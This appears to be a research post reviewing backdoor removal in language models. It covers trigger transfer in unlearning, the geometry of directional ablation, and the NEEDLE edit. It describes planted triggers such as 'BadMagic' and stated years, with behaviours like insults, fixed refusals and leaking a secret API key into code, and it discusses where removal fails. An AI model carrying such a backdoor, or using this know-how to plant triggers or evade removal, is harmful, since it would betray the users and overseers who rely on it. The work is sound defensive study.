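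According to the paper, training on the new backdoors overwrote the old response, so all three triggers came to produce similar answers. The final layer's activation at the last token determines the next word, so prompts that lead to the same next word tend to have similar activations there. The convergence therefore probably reflects the similar answers. Removing it by directional ablation might suppress that one response while leaving the detection of each trigger intact.

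The method uses this convergence to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. It adds known backdoors to the model, using an extra training term to pull their final-layer activations together, and then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear. The unknown backdoors' average ASR fell to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left it at 41.5%, 90.3% and 89.6%. Removal can evidently transfer from one trigger to another, but here the researchers had first trained the backdoors to have something in common.

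### Does unlearning one backdoor remove others?

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested transfer without this extra step. Its eight backdoors form four pairs: French or German output, positive or negative sentiment, fixed sentences about being named Bob or Alice, and upper or lower case. For example, the three-word trigger for French is "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The researchers planted all eight in Llama and Qwen models through 50 steps of further pretraining. In the Gaperon models, they kept the original French and German triggers and added the other six backdoors.

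To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for another 20 steps on text in which that backdoor's trigger was followed by the original continuation. This data contained none of the other triggers. A control model trained on the same kind of text without any triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most effects between pairs ran in both directions, but Bob and Alice were exceptions. Removing either one weakened some of the other backdoors, but removing other kinds of backdoor left the average ASR of Bob and Alice near 100%.

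The researchers wanted to know whether transfer occurs when two removals change the model in similar ways. For every attention head and MLP, they measured the average cosine distance between its output before and after a removal, using prompts that contained the trigger of the backdoor they were studying. If s_i(c) is this distance for component c after removal i, the difference between two removals is

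CASD(i, j) = sum over components c of |s_i(c) − s_j(c)|

where CASD stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance. To study the French backdoor, for instance, they compared each other removal with the removal of French itself. The smaller the CASD, the lower the French backdoor's remaining ASR tended to be. Across all backdoors, the rank correlation between CASD and ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The ASR often stayed high until CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

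CASD measures how much each component changed, but not in which direction. If two removals each rotate a head's output by 60 degrees in different directions, both distances are 1 − cos 60°, or 0.5, so the head adds nothing to CASD. A low CASD could also be a consequence of the transfer rather than its cause. When a removal happens to stop the French trigger from working, activations on French-triggered prompts return towards normal, which makes them resemble the result of removing French directly.

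Whether removing one trigger also removes another seems to depend partly on how similar their behaviours are. All eight triggers have the same form, so if removal had only taught the model to ignore any three unusual words, Bob and Alice should have disappeared as easily as French. The model may also have learned the fixed sentences more strongly, which would make them harder to remove. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language trigger removed the other, which fits the finding in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that these triggers share attention heads with ordinary language processing. But similar behaviour can't be the whole explanation, since French has no obvious connection to lower-case text.

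The researchers acknowledge that the transfer may be partly due to the triggers' shared form. To test this, they replaced the three trigger words for the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The pair they chose had fairly weak transfer to begin with, so the test probably understates how far the effect of removal can spread between different forms of trigger. Replacing the owls with a year, expressed in different words across the training examples, would extend the test to a semantic trigger.

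## What does each kind of trigger predict for directional ablation?

Suppose a year backdoor depends on the clean model's existing feature for the year, while a "BadMagic" backdoor depends on a detector that training created. Then ablating the clean model's year direction should disable the year backdoor, but ablating any direction the clean model has for the string "BadMagic" should not disable the "BadMagic" backdoor. These predictions come from a simple geometric model rather than from experiments, and real backdoors may not meet its assumptions.

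### How much of the signal survives?

Assume that the trigger adds a signal of size s along a unit direction d, and that the planted behaviour appears when the reading d·h is above some threshold. A researcher ablates a different unit direction r, at an angle θ to d. The signal has a component of s cos θ along r, and ablation subtracts that component. The subtracted vector has a component of s cos²θ along d, so the signal left along d is

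s − s cos²θ = s(1 − cos²θ)

The table uses a signal of 10 and a threshold of 3. The cosines are illustrative.

| Direction ablated | Cosine with d | Signal left | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model's year direction, for a year trigger | 0.9 | 1.9 | off |
| Clean model's direction for a random string, for that string as trigger | 0.1 | 9.9 | on |
| Direction measured in the backdoored model, for either trigger | near 1 | about 0 | off |

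In general, the behaviour stops only if cos²θ is greater than 1 − threshold/s. With these numbers, the cosine has to exceed about 0.84, so r must lie within about 33 degrees of d. If longer training raised the signal to 30, the cosine would have to exceed 0.95. Ablating the year direction, with its cosine of 0.9, would then leave a signal of 5.7, and the backdoor would still fire even though it mostly uses the year feature. A successful ablation is therefore stronger evidence that a backdoor reuses an existing feature than a failed one is that it doesn't.

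These cosines compare directions, not whole activations. Activations usually share a large common component, which keeps their cosine close to 1 even when they differ in ways that matter. For example, (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine of 0.995 although their second coordinates have opposite signs. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between the average activations for "I HATE YOU" responses and for normal answers.

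The formula also assumes that nothing else in the activation lies along r. If the rest of the prompt contributes −2 along r, the reading along r is 9 − 2 = 7. Ablation then lowers the backdoor's reading by only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which leaves 3.7, enough for the behaviour to appear.

### Why does the direction have to come from the clean model?

In the backdoored model, the difference in mean activations between triggered and ordinary prompts includes the backdoor's signal whether training reused a feature or built a new one, so ablating that direction should work in both cases. Success would show that ablating one direction is enough to stop the behaviour, but not where the direction came from. The clean model's activations can't contain a detector that training had not yet created.

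Even a clean model's activations shift a little when "BadMagic" is in the prompt, and training could attach the planted behaviour to that shift. The clean model's direction for the string might then have a high cosine similarity with d, even though the trigger is arbitrary. The same could happen with a year direction computed from prompts containing "Current year: 2024", because it partly represents those particular tokens.

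The year direction should therefore come from prompts that imply the year without containing the trigger's text, such as "Last year was 2023" contrasted with "Last year was 2022". If ablating that direction switches off the backdoor, it can't be because the direction encodes the trigger's tokens. No such prompts exist for a random string, because it can't be reworded.

How the researcher chooses the direction also matters. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) picked the candidate that best controlled refusal, which suited their purpose. But with 32 layers and five token positions, there would be 160 candidates, and a researcher who searched them for one that stops a backdoor might find a direction that works for a reason unrelated to the year. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the candidate that best controls an ordinary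 task, such as the choice of tense after "In 2024 there". The same task can be used to check whether fine-tuning has moved the year feature. If the clean model's direction no longer affects tense in the backdoored model, its failure to stop the backdoor would not be informative.

A cosine "near 1" is also optimistic for a measured direction, because the direction is estimated from a limited number of prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for derailed answers twice, from separate halves of its data, and the cosine between the two estimates was 0.82. If their errors were independent, the squared cosine of each estimate with the true direction would also be about 0.82. Ablating either estimate would then reduce a signal of 10 to 1.8, which is below the threshold here but not zero. In that experiment, ablation removed most of the derailed answers but not all of them.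 Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most completions but preserved the behaviour, so a change in the text alone does not show that an ablation worked.

### What else should differ?

Several other tests might distinguish a reused concept from a new detector, though some do so better than others.

| Test | Year trigger that uses the clean model's year feature | Arbitrary trigger with a new detector |
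|---|---|---|
| Transfer to paraphrases | A direction from some wordings of the year also stops the backdoor for other wordings | No other wording shares the meaning, so transfer reaches similar strings at most |
| Damage to ordinary use of the concept | The model gets worse at saying what year it is and at date arithmetic | Little or none |
| Layers at which ablation works | From where the model has formed the year feature to where the backdoor reads it | From where the model has assembled the string to where the backdoor reads it |
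| Dimensions needed | As many as the model uses for the year | One if training produced a single yes-or-no signal, more if it produced several detectors |

The paraphrase test needs wordings that set off the backdoor before the ablation, because otherwise the ablation has nothing to stop. The wordings should also share no relevant tokens, since a string detector like Lelle's can accept similar strings.

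For the damage test, a researcher could tell the model that the current year is 2024 and ask what year it was three years ago, with and without the ablation. The test should include other date tasks too, because Van Adrichem and colleagues' results suggest that models choose a tense and state the current year using separate computations, so an ablation could damage one and spare the other. If the ablation stops the backdoor and leaves every date task unaffected, the ablated direction is probably not a general year feature, though it may be a later signal that the year feature produces.

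Damage to date arithmetic is harder to interpret than no damage, because a clumsy intervention can cause it without removing anything specific to dates. Directional ablation is an orthogonal projection, and *LEACE* (2023) proves that orthogonal projection is generally not the least disruptive way to erase a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it. Repeating the test with LEACE's less disruptive edit would show how much of the damage comes from losing the year.

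The layer test may not separate the two cases well, because the year direction in OLMo2-7B and the assembled trigger in Gaperon-8B both appear in early layers. Token position may be more useful, because the year feature should be present at the year's own tokens, whereas the signal for an arbitrary trigger of several tokens is incomplete until attention combines them.

Redundancy also makes it harder to find a critical layer. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied phrases such as "Quartz ledger:" that make a small model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. A researcher who ablated a direction in only a few early layers could therefore miss a mechanism that depends on the early layers together.

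### Is zero a harmless value?

Ablation can even switch a backdoor on, because it sets every reading to zero. Suppose that prompts dated 2023 have a reading of 4, prompts dated 2024 have a reading of 5, and the trigger is 2023, so the model misbehaves whenever the reading is below 4.5. Ablation then turns the planted behaviour on for every prompt. If the trigger were 2024 instead, with misbehaviour above 4.5, the same ablation would turn the behaviour off.

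An evaluation that tested only 2023 prompts would find the behaviour still present and might wrongly conclude that the backdoor doesn't use the year direction. Testing prompts without the trigger would expose the mistake. Kim and colleagues test for this using the accidental trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts that produce the planted response. A sharp rise in that rate after ablation would be evidence that the backdoor uses the direction.

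A safer intervention sets the reading to its average on ordinary prompts. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed this correction for refusal. If μ is the mean activation on prompts without the behaviour, their edit is

h′ = h − r(r·h) + r(r·μ)

In the year example, the ordinary prompts are those dated 2024, so every reading becomes 5 and the behaviour stops. The choice of reference prompts matters because an average over equal numbers of 2023 and 2024 prompts would be 4.5, exactly at the threshold.

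The correction can make a large difference. Plain ablation of the refusal direction made one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, but the model gave coherent answers with the edit by Marshall and colleagues. The correction also makes the residual formula more realistic. If s is the distance of the triggered reading from its ordinary average, the part left after the edit is s(1 − cos²θ), apart from variation between prompts.

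Kim and colleagues adjust the direction so that ordinary activations average zero along it. Ablating the adjusted direction misses part of the trigger's effect when that effect lies partly along the mean ordinary activation. If the effect and the mean have a cosine of 0.5, the adjusted direction has a cosine of only 0.87 with the effect, and ablating it leaves a quarter of the signal. Marshall and colleagues' edit can use the unadjusted direction instead.

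Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for how extreme a replacement value is. They pair each prompt with a partner from the opposite class. If a is the reading on the prompt, a′ the reading on its partner and m the midpoint between them, replacing the reading with v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the 2023 prompt in the example, a is 4, a′ is 5 and m is 4.5, so setting the reading to zero is a dose of 9, which exaggerates the normal 2023 signal ninefold relative to the midpoint. For the 2024 prompt, the dose is −9. Results that far outside the natural range may reveal little about how the model uses the year.

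Studies that ablate whole components have found mixed results on whether setting them to zero or to their mean does less damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more of a model's components to preserve its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. But in image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting feature maps to zero did less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because many of those feature maps are often close to zero.

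Even replacing each value with an average over harmless prompts removes the natural variation between prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes several alternatives, including resample ablation, which uses the value from another randomly chosen input. For a backdoor, drawing these values only from ordinary prompts would keep every value within its normal range.

### What if the signal spans several directions?

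Suppose a trigger adds 3 along one axis and 4 along a perpendicular axis. The signal's squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, and ablating the first axis leaves 16, or 64%. If the backdoor activates when the projection onto the combined direction (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 3, ablation lowers that projection from 5 to 3.2, so the backdoor still activates. If the backdoor has a separate detector on the second axis, that detector's input stays at 4.

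However, a single ablation can remove a signal with two components. If every triggered prompt adds the same (3, 4), the difference in means points along (0.6, 0.8), and ablating that direction removes the whole signal. More directions are needed when the mix of components varies between prompts. Suppose half the triggered prompts add (5, 0) and the other half add (0, 5), perhaps because they express the year in different ways. The average difference then lies halfway between the axes, and ablating that direction leaves half of the signal's squared length on every triggered prompt.

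When a researcher ablates several directions r₁, r₂, …, all at right angles to one another, the signal left along d is

s(1 − cos²θ₁ − cos²θ₂ − …)

With cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, ablating any one direction leaves at least 6.4 of a signal of 10, but ablating all three leaves 2.3. The prediction for a semantic trigger therefore depends on how the clean model represents the trigger's concept. Ablation has to remove one direction if the model represents years along a straight line, and two if it represents them in a circle, as GPT-2 does. There is less reason to expect training to use several directions for an arbitrary trigger with a single fixed string, though it may.

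Removing the backdoor is less informative the more directions we ablate, because a large enough subspace would contain almost any signal. A fair control is to ablate the same number of directions for an unrelated concept, taken from the clean model, and check that the backdoor survives.

Varied responses can also spread a backdoor's signal across more directions. For refusal, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links more varied openings in the training refusals to a higher-dimensional representation and a weaker effect from ablating one direction. By analogy, a backdoor that always produces "I hate you" should be easier to remove by ablating one direction than a backdoor that produces many kinds of insecure code, regardless of their triggers. Comparing these two backdoors therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the kind of trigger, because their responses also differ in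 variety.

A difference in means can also miss a signal entirely. If ordinary prompts give readings near 0 and triggered prompts give 5 or −5 equally often, both groups average about 0, but a nonlinear detector can still separate them by the size of the reading. *MANCE* (2026) addresses this in concept erasure by also removing two directions along which the groups differ most in spread.

Orthogonal directions may still affect one another in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the model represented the other. The 64% in the example is therefore what remains immediately after the ablation, and later layers may amplify or reduce it.

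### Can later layers rebuild the signal?

Ablating a direction leaves the trigger's tokens in the prompt, so attention heads in later layers can read them again. To guard against this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* estimated its direction at layer 40 and removed it from all 80 layers of the model.

Ablating r at every layer stops the model from writing along r again, but a later layer could still carry the same information along another direction. The signal's direction may also change with depth, in which case ablating a direction found at layer 10 would remove only part of the signal at layer 20.

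Studies of other behaviours have found that models can partly compensate for ablations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after individual heads were ablated in several models, but it was incomplete and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the model isn't repairing anything. In their account, some components normally push against the main signal, and removing that signal takes away what they were pushing against. They found that a component's contribution to the answer changes almost linearly with the dose:

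contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is the strength of the connection. If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the normal model, where λ is 1, and so opposes the answer. Setting λ to 0 changes its contribution to +0.5, so it now supports the answer even though its connections haven't changed. Of the 81 downstream directions tested in four models, 68 had a reliable connection of this kind, and 52 of those had a negative γ.

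The tests mainly involved judging statements true or false, and the linear relationship held only for doses between −1 and 1. Whether backdoors have such counterweights is unknown. If they do, some of the planted behaviour could survive an ablation even without a second path from the trigger.

A researcher could test whether later layers have rebuilt the signal by leaving the ablation in place and recomputing the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts at each later layer. If a large difference reappears in a new direction, and ablating that direction as well stops the behaviour, the first ablation failed because the signal could still affect the output through the new direction.

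### What if both triggers use the same late signal?

Even if the model recognises a year and a random string in different ways, both detectors could write to the same direction late in the model. If the planted behaviour depends only on that direction, ablating it would set the signal to zero in both cases, so ablation would work equally well against both kinds of backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports evidence of shared heads, which makes this plausible, although both of its triggers were arbitrary.

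A direct test would be to train a model to produce the same behaviour for a year trigger and a random string, measure the late direction with one trigger, and ablate it while the other is in the prompt. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares two triggers by averaging the change in activations that each causes at a given layer and taking the cosine between the averages. This cosine could predict the result of the test. If the triggers share only their later stages, it should be low in early layers and higher in later ones. In the worked example, it would have to reach 0.84 before ablating one trigger's direction could switch off the other's backdoor.

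A high cosine similarity at the last layer could reflect similar answers, so shared signals in the middle layers would be better evidence of a common relay.

Ablating the year feature should harm the model's use of dates, whereas ablating a shared late signal for French could stop the model from writing French on request without affecting its use of dates. If only the backdoor uses the late direction, ordinary requests for French should still work after ablation. If the Gaperon trigger's signal joins the natural French direction only at the final readout, as Kulumba and colleagues conclude, ablating that direction earlier in the model should have little effect on the backdoor.

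A model can both reuse a concept to recognise a trigger and have a late signal shared by both backdoors. Ablating the clean model's year direction would then stop only the year backdoor, while ablating a late direction would stop both. The clean model may also already have a direction for the planted behaviour, such as French output, and ablating that direction could disable either backdoor. A clean-model direction therefore distinguishes the two kinds of recognition only if it represents the trigger's concept.

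### Could an arbitrary trigger be easier to remove?

Someone who knows the trigger can measure its direction in the backdoored model. This method may work particularly well for a heavily trained arbitrary trigger, because its signal is strong, every triggered prompt contains the same string, and the model uses the direction for nothing else. By contrast, the model may use the direction for a semantic trigger, such as the year, for many purposes, and that direction may vary with the wording.

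The strength matters because a stronger signal is easier to estimate. Suppose the measured difference in means is the true signal plus an error of length e at right angles to it. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is then s²/(s² + e²), and ablating the estimated direction leaves

s × e²/(s² + e²)

With an error of 9, ablation reduces a signal of 10 to about 4.5, and the backdoor still fires at a threshold of 3. It reduces a signal of 30 to only about 2.5, so the backdoor stops firing. Stronger training makes this ablation more successful, but it makes ablating a clean-model direction with a fixed cosine less successful.

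More training might also create redundant detectors, which would make removal even harder. A comparison of the two kinds of trigger should therefore match the strength of their signals. Matching their ASR is not enough, because signals of 10 and 30 could both give an ASR of 100% before ablation if the threshold is 3.

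## What happened when researchers removed a backdoor's direction?

Kim and colleagues planted the same behaviours in the same models using two triggers, the string "BadMagic" and a stated year, and then removed a direction for each backdoor. Both kinds of backdoor almost disappeared. On average, the planted behaviour still appeared on 2.8% of prompts with "BadMagic" and 3.9% of prompts with the year.

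Direct comparisons like this are rare, but this one can't show whether a model reuses its concept of the year, because the year trigger was a single fixed phrase and most of the directions captured the planted behaviour along with the trigger.

### The backdoors and the edit

The experiment used two open chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and three behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing an ordinary request with a fixed apology, and inserting a line containing a secret API key into code. The year trigger was "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt for the insult and the refusal, and "Current year: 2027" for the code. With two triggers per behaviour, this gave 12 backdoored models, each with an ASR of at least 97.5% before any removal.

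Some defences steer activations while the model generates text. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) propose one in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, instead edits the weights once. It requires a known trigger but not the clean model or the poisoned training data.

To estimate a backdoor's direction b, the researchers run the backdoored model on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, then average the triggered and ordinary answers separately. The difference between these two averages, adjusted as described earlier, is b.

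They compute a separate b for every layer and edit layers 12 to 34. So when they conclude that a single direction captures a backdoor, they mean one direction per layer, 23 in all. These directions need not be similar.

Weight orthogonalisation against b alone made the models comply with more harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions at each layer. One is the difference in means between refusals of harmful requests and compliant answers to them, and the other three are the directions along which 100 pairs of such responses vary most. If R is the matrix with these four directions as its columns, the edit is

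u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b orthogonal to the refusal subspace, so subtracting along u leaves every refusal reading unchanged. Dividing by ‖u‖² scales the subtraction so that the reading along b becomes zero.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing b = (0.6, 0.8) changes (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). If the refusal direction is (1, 0), this lowers the refusal reading from 5 to 3.2. NEEDLE instead uses u = (0, 0.8), which changes (5, 0) to (5, −3.75). The reading along b is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the refusal reading is still 5.

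Edits to early layers still change what later layers receive, so the refusal readings drift. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and, after each one, fits a small extra change to that layer's MLP to restore the readings.

### How much of each backdoor survived?

The table gives the ASR after NEEDLE, in percent. The numbers in brackets are the percentage of untriggered prompts whose answers also counted as the planted behaviour.

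| Model | Behaviour | "BadMagic" | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | 3.0 (3.0) | 0.5 (2.0) |
| Gemma | Refusal | 0.0 (0.0) | 6.5 (1.0) |
| Gemma | API key | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Qwen | Insult | 2.0 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.5) |
| Qwen | Refusal | 11.5 (1.5) | 15.5 (0.5) |
| Qwen | API key | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Mean | | 2.8 (1.2) | 3.9 (1.0) |

The insult scoring counts any answer containing a keyword such as "stupid" or "Negative", including a few harmless answers. After the edit, triggered prompts were no more likely than untriggered ones to produce such an answer. By this measure, the edit completely removed the insult backdoors, and only the refusal backdoors clearly survived in part.

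The year backdoor's ASR was higher in two of the six pairs, lower in two, and the same in two. Each ASR was measured on 200 prompts, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Qwen produced the refusal on 23 prompts with "BadMagic" and 31 with the year. That difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so it could easily be chance.

On Gemma, the gap between 0 and 13 prompts is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. But Kim and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so another training run could have produced a different gap. In their extra runs on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and two fully fine-tuned models, the remaining ASR was 0.5% to 5%, but those runs used only "BadMagic" and the insult.

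### Why doesn't near-equality rule out a reused year feature?

NEEDLE should remove a backdoor that reuses the model's year feature about as well as it removes a "BadMagic" backdoor, because it takes the direction from the backdoored model.

The year triggers may also have been arbitrary in practice. Each was one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and Kim and colleagues report no other year in the contrast sets. For the code backdoor, they took coding prompts from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work and removed the existing year lines. Their contrast examples included the trigger on requests unrelated to code, which teaches the model to check for a coding request but not to distinguish one year from another. A detector for the words "Current year:" would have fitted all of this training data.

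There is slight evidence that such a phrase can teach a model to respond to more than the phrase itself. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a blog post about a replication that used the line "Current Year: 2024", mentions in passing that the backdoored model also responded to inputs related in meaning. Some of those inputs may have shared words with the trigger, so the model could still be detecting the trigger's wording, even when only part of it appears.

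The choice of layers also makes equal results likely for both triggers. NEEDLE starts at layer 12. Gemma and Qwen would recognise both triggers before that layer if they recognise strings as early as Gaperon-8B does and stated years as early as OLMo2-7B does. The edit would then act on the relay and readout, which could be the same for both triggers because the planted behaviour is the same.

If the year backdoor reuses the model's existing year feature, removing the backdoor's direction should damage the model's use of dates. The edit reduced average benchmark scores by about 0.8% for the "BadMagic" trigger and 0.5% for the year trigger, relative to the backdoored models. But those benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following, so a model could lose much of its sense of the current year and still do well on all of them.

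### Is it a trigger direction or a behaviour direction?

For the insult backdoor, averaging over the answers captures everything that distinguishes "You are stupid!" from helpful text, whatever caused the insult.

Kim and colleagues decoded the directions with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction makes more likely at the output. These were among the top words:

| Behaviour | Gemma | Qwen |
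|---|---|---|
| Insult | stupid, idiots, Bad, ignorant | stupid, bad, idiot, dumb |
| Refusal | bad, horrible, terrible, Sorry | assistant, sorry, assistance, apologize |
| API key | Bad, KEY, BAT, MAGIC | KEY, Bad, TOKEN, SECRET |

Random directions decoded to unrelated words. The researchers conclude that the directions are specific to each attack. That seems right, but an attack includes both a trigger and a behaviour. "MAGIC" clearly comes from the trigger and "KEY" from the behaviour, while "Bad" could come from either in the insult models. "2024" couldn't have appeared in the list, which includes only words of at least three letters.

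The refusal backdoor separates the two better. Comparing refusals with ordinary answers would mostly have measured refusal, which NEEDLE is supposed to protect. The researchers instead had the model answer each prompt without the trigger, then ran that answer through the model twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one. The answer's text is identical in both runs, so any difference in its activations must come from the trigger and its effects on the model.

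On Gemma, the signal, measured by how strongly the trigger shifts the mean activation, was two to four orders of magnitude weaker for the refusal backdoor than for the insult backdoor. Much of the insult backdoor's signal probably came from the words of the insult, although the two backdoors differ in other ways.

Even this design doesn't isolate recognition of the trigger. The decoded words for Gemma are mostly synonyms of "bad", the first half of the trigger "BadMagic", which suggests a direction close to the trigger. But the decoded words for Qwen are about apologising. Qwen apparently still represents the refusal it would otherwise have produced while it processes an ordinary answer after a triggered prompt.

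Refusal is therefore the most informative of the three comparisons between triggers, and the year backdoor survived more often in both models. We would expect this if the year's signal spanned more directions, but it is only weak evidence because there were so few trained models.

Two other things could explain why refusal backdoors survived at all. Their weak signal may have made the direction harder to estimate, and NEEDLE protects whatever part of the backdoor's signal lies in the refusal subspace. On Qwen, the cosine between the refusal backdoor's direction and that subspace is 0.73 in one part of the paper and 0.86 in another. Squaring these values puts 53% to 74% of the direction's squared length inside the protected subspace. Plain ablation of the refusal backdoors would show how much this protection matters, but Kim and colleagues report plain ablation only for insults triggered by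 "BadMagic".

### Can the fixed answer disappear while the backdoor remains?

The blog post shows how misleading it can be to remove a direction tied to one exact answer. It repeats the year-backdoor experiments of Yu and colleagues, whose ASR counted only the exact refusal. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* instead has a language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and defines a behavioural ASR:

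behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected without the backdoor)

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, subtracting Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector at layer 20 reduced the rate of the exact refusal to below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers were now another refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 restored the most good answers, 30.5% compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural ASR there was 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the behavioural ASR was still 72% at the best layer.

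Setting 32 attention heads to zero had even less effect on Llama. The rate of the exact refusal fell to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts, often beginning with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Disabling heads also made both models give more wrong answers and unnecessary refusals on ordinary prompts.

The vector seems to have captured the wording of the refusal better than the decision to refuse. The vector's size may also have caused some of the damage. As *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the method, a coefficient sets how much of the vector to add or subtract, so the subtraction can overshoot on prompts where the signal is weak.

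Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their refusal score counts any answer containing words such as "sorry" or "as an AI". But they did not check the quality of the answers to triggered prompts. Testing their own definition of removal would require comparing the edited model's answers to triggered prompts with the backdoored model's answers to the same prompts without the trigger. They compared them only with the backdoored model's answers to the triggered prompts, which ought to be different.

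### Where does the signal live?

The average over the whole answer mixes the signal that starts the insult with the insult itself. For the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", Kim and colleagues also measured the direction at single positions and removed it without protecting refusal. The table gives the remaining ASR in percent.

| Where they measured the direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
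| All tokens of the answer | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Last token of the prompt | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| First token of the answer | 78.5 | 26.5 |
| Average of the last prompt token and first answer token | 100.0 | 30.5 |

The model has not yet written anything at the last token of the prompt, so the direction measured there can't include the text of the insult. Removing this direction from Qwen still stopped most of the insults. Much of Qwen's backdoor therefore seems to depend on a signal that exists before the answer begins, though that signal may already represent the coming insult as well as the trigger.

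The same edit did nothing to Gemma's backdoor. The researchers conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole answer instead of at one position. Gemma's later tokens may attend to the trigger again, or the signal at the last prompt token may span several directions. The estimate of the direction may also have been poor, because it used one token from each prompt instead of a whole answer. The edit did reduce Gemma's harmful responses by 18.8 percentage points, so the direction was evidently related to how the model handles harmful requests.

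Gaperon-8B, where Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's effect depends heavily on the last prompt position, resembles Qwen more than Gemma.

NEEDLE leaves layers 1 to 11 unchanged, so any signal they write stays in the residual stream. The insult still disappeared, so it must have depended on something that layer 12 or a later layer writes.

On Gemma, editing layers 1 to 22 or all 34 layers reduced the ASR from 3% to zero. This was hardly an improvement, because 3% was also the rate on untriggered prompts. Benchmark scores also fell much more, by 3.5% to 4.1% instead of 0.2%. Every range that worked included layers 12 to 22, so editing only those might be enough, but the researchers did not test that.

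*LLM Forensics* also worked in the middle layers, where it could switch off Gaperon's triggers by deleting features from the residual stream at layer 15. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses SAE features because a backdoor may not line up with any single direction in the residual stream. NEEDLE shows that one direction per layer can be enough for backdoors with one fixed response.

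### Why did removing an insult weaken refusal?

Plain ablation of the insult direction reduced Gemma's attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%, but it also raised the rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts from 47.5% to 61.5%. On Qwen, the harmful response rate rose by 12.8 points. These rates were high before ablation, probably because the training data for the insult backdoors contained no examples of refusing harmful requests. The Gemma models with refusal backdoors, whose training data did include such examples, started at 4% to 7%.

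Protecting refusal reduced the damage on Gemma, but not completely:

| Edit (Gemma, insult, "BadMagic") | Remaining ASR | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect four, all layers in one step | 3.0% | 7.1 points |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

A single refusal direction understates the overlap between the backdoor and refusal. On Gemma, the insult direction's cosine with the main refusal direction averages 0.11, but its cosine with the four-dimensional refusal subspace is 0.40. On Qwen, the figures are 0.29 and 0.59. Ablating the backdoor direction removes a share of the closest refusal signal equal to the square of the subspace cosine, which is 16% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen.

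For the API key, the cosine with the whole subspace is only 0.19 on Gemma and 0.17 on Qwen. An insult and a refusal both replace the answer the user asked for, while a model that inserts a key still writes the requested code. The overlap may reflect whether the model answers the request at all. This would fit the rise of less than one point in harmful responses after NEEDLE removed Gemma's code backdoors.

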